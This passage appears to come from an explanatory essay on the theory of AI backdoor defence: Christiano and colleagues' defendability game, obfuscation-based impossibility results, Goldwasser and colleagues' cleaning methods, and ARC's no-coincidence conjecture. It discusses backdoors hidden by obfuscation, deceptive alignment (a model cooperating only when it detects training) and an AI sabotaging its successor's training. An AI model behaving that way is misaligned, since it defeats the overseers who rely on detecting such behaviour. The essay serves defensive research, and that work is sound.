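2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which he has.

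The defender gets a full description of the function and can see its outputs on random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, provided he can monitor the model in use and the attacker can't change the model again after seeing the defence.

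The attacker must choose f before he sees the trigger, because otherwise the defender can lose even when the functions are very simple. Consider functions that output 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

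### Defence without computing limits

If the defender has unlimited computing power, his chances depend on how flexible the class is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class outputs those values. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the functions that output 1 for all numbers above some threshold and 0 for all others have VC dimension 1. At any single point, some of them output 0 and others output 1, but none outputs 1 at the lower of two points and 0 at the higher.

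Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/d. He can't do much better in general, because on d shattered points the answers at the other points reveal nothing about the answer at the last one. An altered answer there looks as natural as the original.

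The defender wins by learning what a normal function would do. He takes a batch of random inputs with the function's answers, uses them to predict the answer for the input he is checking, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. If d is 10, ε is one in a million and a batch has about 200,000 samples, the chance that any sample in the batch has an altered answer is at most one in five. The defender repeats this with a few thousand fresh batches and takes a majority vote, which provably limits his chance of losing to about 0.015%.

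Large neural networks are much more flexible. Their VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights the theorem guarantees little unless the altered inputs are much rarer than one in a billion. But the theorem has to hold for the worst functions in the class, and the networks people train may be more regular.

### Defence in polynomial time

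The prediction step in that method takes exponential time. A faster one exists if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to almost certainly produce a rule that is right on almost all inputs. Christiano and colleagues replace the slow step with such an algorithm to prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

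The reverse is false, at least for functions with access to a random oracle. The counterexample is a class of 2^n unrelated random functions. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first.

Polynomial-size circuits can compute anything a fast program can. Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defence for the class of all such circuits does noticeably better than guessing, even when f and f* differ on a single input. Their proof requires that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites circuits while preserving their behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. In 2021 Aayush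 Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win the same game. The VC dimension of a class of functions is at most the number of bits needed to describe one of them. So if circuits have million-bit descriptions and 128-bit inputs, and the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2^128 inputs, this defender's chance of losing is below 2^-100. The circuit contains all the evidence needed to win, and a defender with limited computation fails only because, under the hardness assumption, he can't extract it.

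### Checking how a decision tree reached its answer

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is much faster than learning.

Each leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^-k of inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in f and one at depth k* in f*, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^-(k + k*) of all inputs. If ε is 2^-60, the two depths must therefore add up to at least 60. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching depth 30 or more, so the trigger's leaf is almost certainly above depth 30 in f, which puts its leaf in f* below depth 30. The defender runs the tree once and rejects the input if its leaf is at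 depth 30 or more.

This defence needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it depends only on how the function computed this one answer. They would like to find more such defences, but the obvious extensions can fail. For logical formulas, a defender might flag any input that sends an unusual combination of values to some gate. Thomas Read found a formula with one altered input in which each gate receives each possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs, so this check would flag nothing.

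Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. AISI calls finding one a central theoretical challenge for work on backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 result, compares the other approach to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting modulo some number is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. We can still use it to add x and y reliably, without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. We pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If we repeat this 201 times with fresh random numbers, the most common result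 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models by requiring the cleaned model to be essentially the same as one from a source the defender trusts, such as an honest training run, whether or not the suspect model has a backdoor.

1. The suspect model must be accurate on average. The defender can test this with a modest number of random examples.
2. The true answers must come close to following a known, simple kind of rule. The defender generally has to assume this.

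Only the second condition is a security assumption. It concerns the world rather than the attacker, who controls the model but not the facts it predicts. This game differs in several ways from the one with a random trigger.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Random | Chosen by the attacker |
| Inputs and true answers | Chosen by the attacker | Set by nature |
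| Defender's access to the model | Full description | Questions and answers only |
| Defender's aim | Recognise the trigger | Give an answer the attacker can't influence |

Suppose the true answer is a linear function of n features and inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To correct a possible error in the model's answer for one input, the defender picks two random points on a line with it, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The model is right almost everywhere, so it is probably right at both points. The defender extends the straight line through the two answers to the original input, repeats this with new points, and takes the median of the results. Averaging the model's answers near the input would not work, because an attacker could corrupt the whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

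Training a new linear model takes a number of labelled examples proportional to n. The cleaning method needs none, and the number of queries it makes to the suspect model doesn't grow with n. But it works by extending a line, which magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth, the suspect model must usually be within δ/(20n), which for 100 features means 2,000 times as accurate. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the δ margin. A refined version removes any systematic bias and loses less accuracy if the noise in the true answers is harmless. For polynomials, the loss grows roughly as (nd²)^d, where d is now the degree. With 100 features and degree 2, that is a factor of 160,000, ignoring constants.

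Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to clean a whole model at once if its input features are yes-or-no and the true function is close to a weighted sum of a few parities, each with substantial weight. A parity records whether an odd number of certain features are "yes". The suspect model is so close to the true function that it must contain the same parities. The defender uses the model to identify these parities, then estimates their weights from fresh data, so the attacker has no influence on the result. The method works for shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features.

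Tax fraud probably doesn't follow any of these rules, and nobody has shown that the tasks people give language models do. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

A defender who can't assume anything so simple about the world might instead hope that a model's surprising behaviour always has a structural cause that a short explanation could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a principle like this for mathematics in general. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, he would expect there to be a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) states a version precise enough to be true or false.

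It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that

1. for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, and
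2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all 60-bit strings, each of these inputs would have about a one in a million chance of an output ending in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be roughly 10^-455,000. The distribution Neyman suggests contains fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so we shouldn't expect even one to have property P by luck. Some circuits do have it for an obvious reason, such as the one that flips every bit.

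If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists, and Neyman's group, believe that is false. The 99% version lets the verifier accept any circuit with suspicious structure, even one without property P, as long as such circuits are rare.

A trained network is also a remarkable coincidence, because it does its task far better than a network with random weights. The center wants explanations of this performance that a computer can use, even if no person can read them. A defender could use them to notice when a model reaches an answer by an abnormal mechanism, or to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any test. The conjecture, if true, would make it more plausible that such explanations exist, but it wouldn't provide them.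 It covers only one property of one kind of circuit, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the advice efficiently.

Failed attempts to refute this conjecture are weaker evidence for it than failed attacks on a cipher are for the cipher's security, because refuting the conjecture would mean proving that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. Neyman suspects that the conjecture is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, in which case they could not be used to prove it either. He thinks researchers could still find a particular verifier that seems to work, and others could then try to fool it.

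### Evidence for and against the conjecture

The calculation above assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles, which is unproved, much like the assumptions behind block ciphers. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) proves the weaker result that small circuits of this kind look nearly random to anyone who sees their outputs on only a limited number of inputs.

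Neyman reports that in experiments, small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. It is an open question whether large circuits with the property do too. His colleagues had earlier proved a no-coincidence principle for triangles in random networks. A network with three groups of 10,000 points and typical connections has on the order of a million triangles, give or take a thousand. If it has well over ten million, a fast verifier can always detect that something is unusual, given a short piece of advice. But they considered the reason for this uninteresting, and moved on to circuits because triangles were too simple a case.

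Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. One critic argued that most true statements about computations have no explanation shorter than running them. Hilton answered that the principle covers only coincidences so unlikely that we wouldn't expect to find even one among all the candidates. This seems a fair reply to the critic's examples of programs that happen to stop after 100 steps. It gives a reason to look for explanations of property P, but it isn't evidence that they are always short.

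*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture's 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to the largest possible share. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. Hilton found the stronger version plausible too, but saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption.

Finding explanations may be harder than establishing that they exist. Dávid Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for over a year and became sceptical, argues in his series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a method for finding explanations has to decide which of a model's countless details to spend its limited computation on, and that nobody knows how to do this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a turn to a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs from its weights more efficiently than by running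 it on random inputs. ARC has since done this for the average output of simple networks with random weights. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that for the structure that training adds, there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

### Does training hide behaviour this well?

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of circuit in their impossibility proof. They study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. No attacker inserts that behaviour, so a theorem about the cleverest possible attacker doesn't show that the behaviour would be undetectable.

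The positive results transfer badly for the same reason. The hidden behaviour wouldn't have to work for a random trigger, and a defence that relies on learning offers little reassurance when learning produced the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also think a trained network could easily be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still struggle to work out what such networks do.

The argument for still worrying about the worst case is that a guarantee with exceptions can fail exactly where someone needs it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* acknowledges that a contrived example of undetectable behaviour might interest only theorists, but says it is particularly important for the center's own research. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* likewise lists the worst case as the target of that research.

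Which side is right depends on the attacker. The company in the tax example can use any technique, so the authority needs protection against the worst case, regardless of what ordinary training tends to produce. For a model that went wrong by accident, the impossibility theorem is too pessimistic. But hidden behaviour may still be hard to find without cryptography, so a guarantee would need an assumption about how well training can hide it, stated clearly enough for others to challenge. The two cases also overlap if an AI system sabotages the training of its successor, a risk that the Alignment Research Center takes seriously.

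It helps the defender to watch the model being made. In the impossibility proof, a defender who knew how the attacker had produced the altered circuit could easily spot the trigger. The center accepts that obfuscated weights would make its analysis hopeless in the worst case, and it plans to record new structure as training adds it. A developer who trains the model himself can do this. The tax authority would need the company to prove how it had trained the model, and such proofs still take far longer than the training itself.

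AISI suggests another way to narrow the gap. Most encryption needs large circuits, whereas researchers may come to understand a model as a small circuit that uses many rules of thumb. AISI asks whether the proofs that backdoors are hard to detect would still hold for models of that form.
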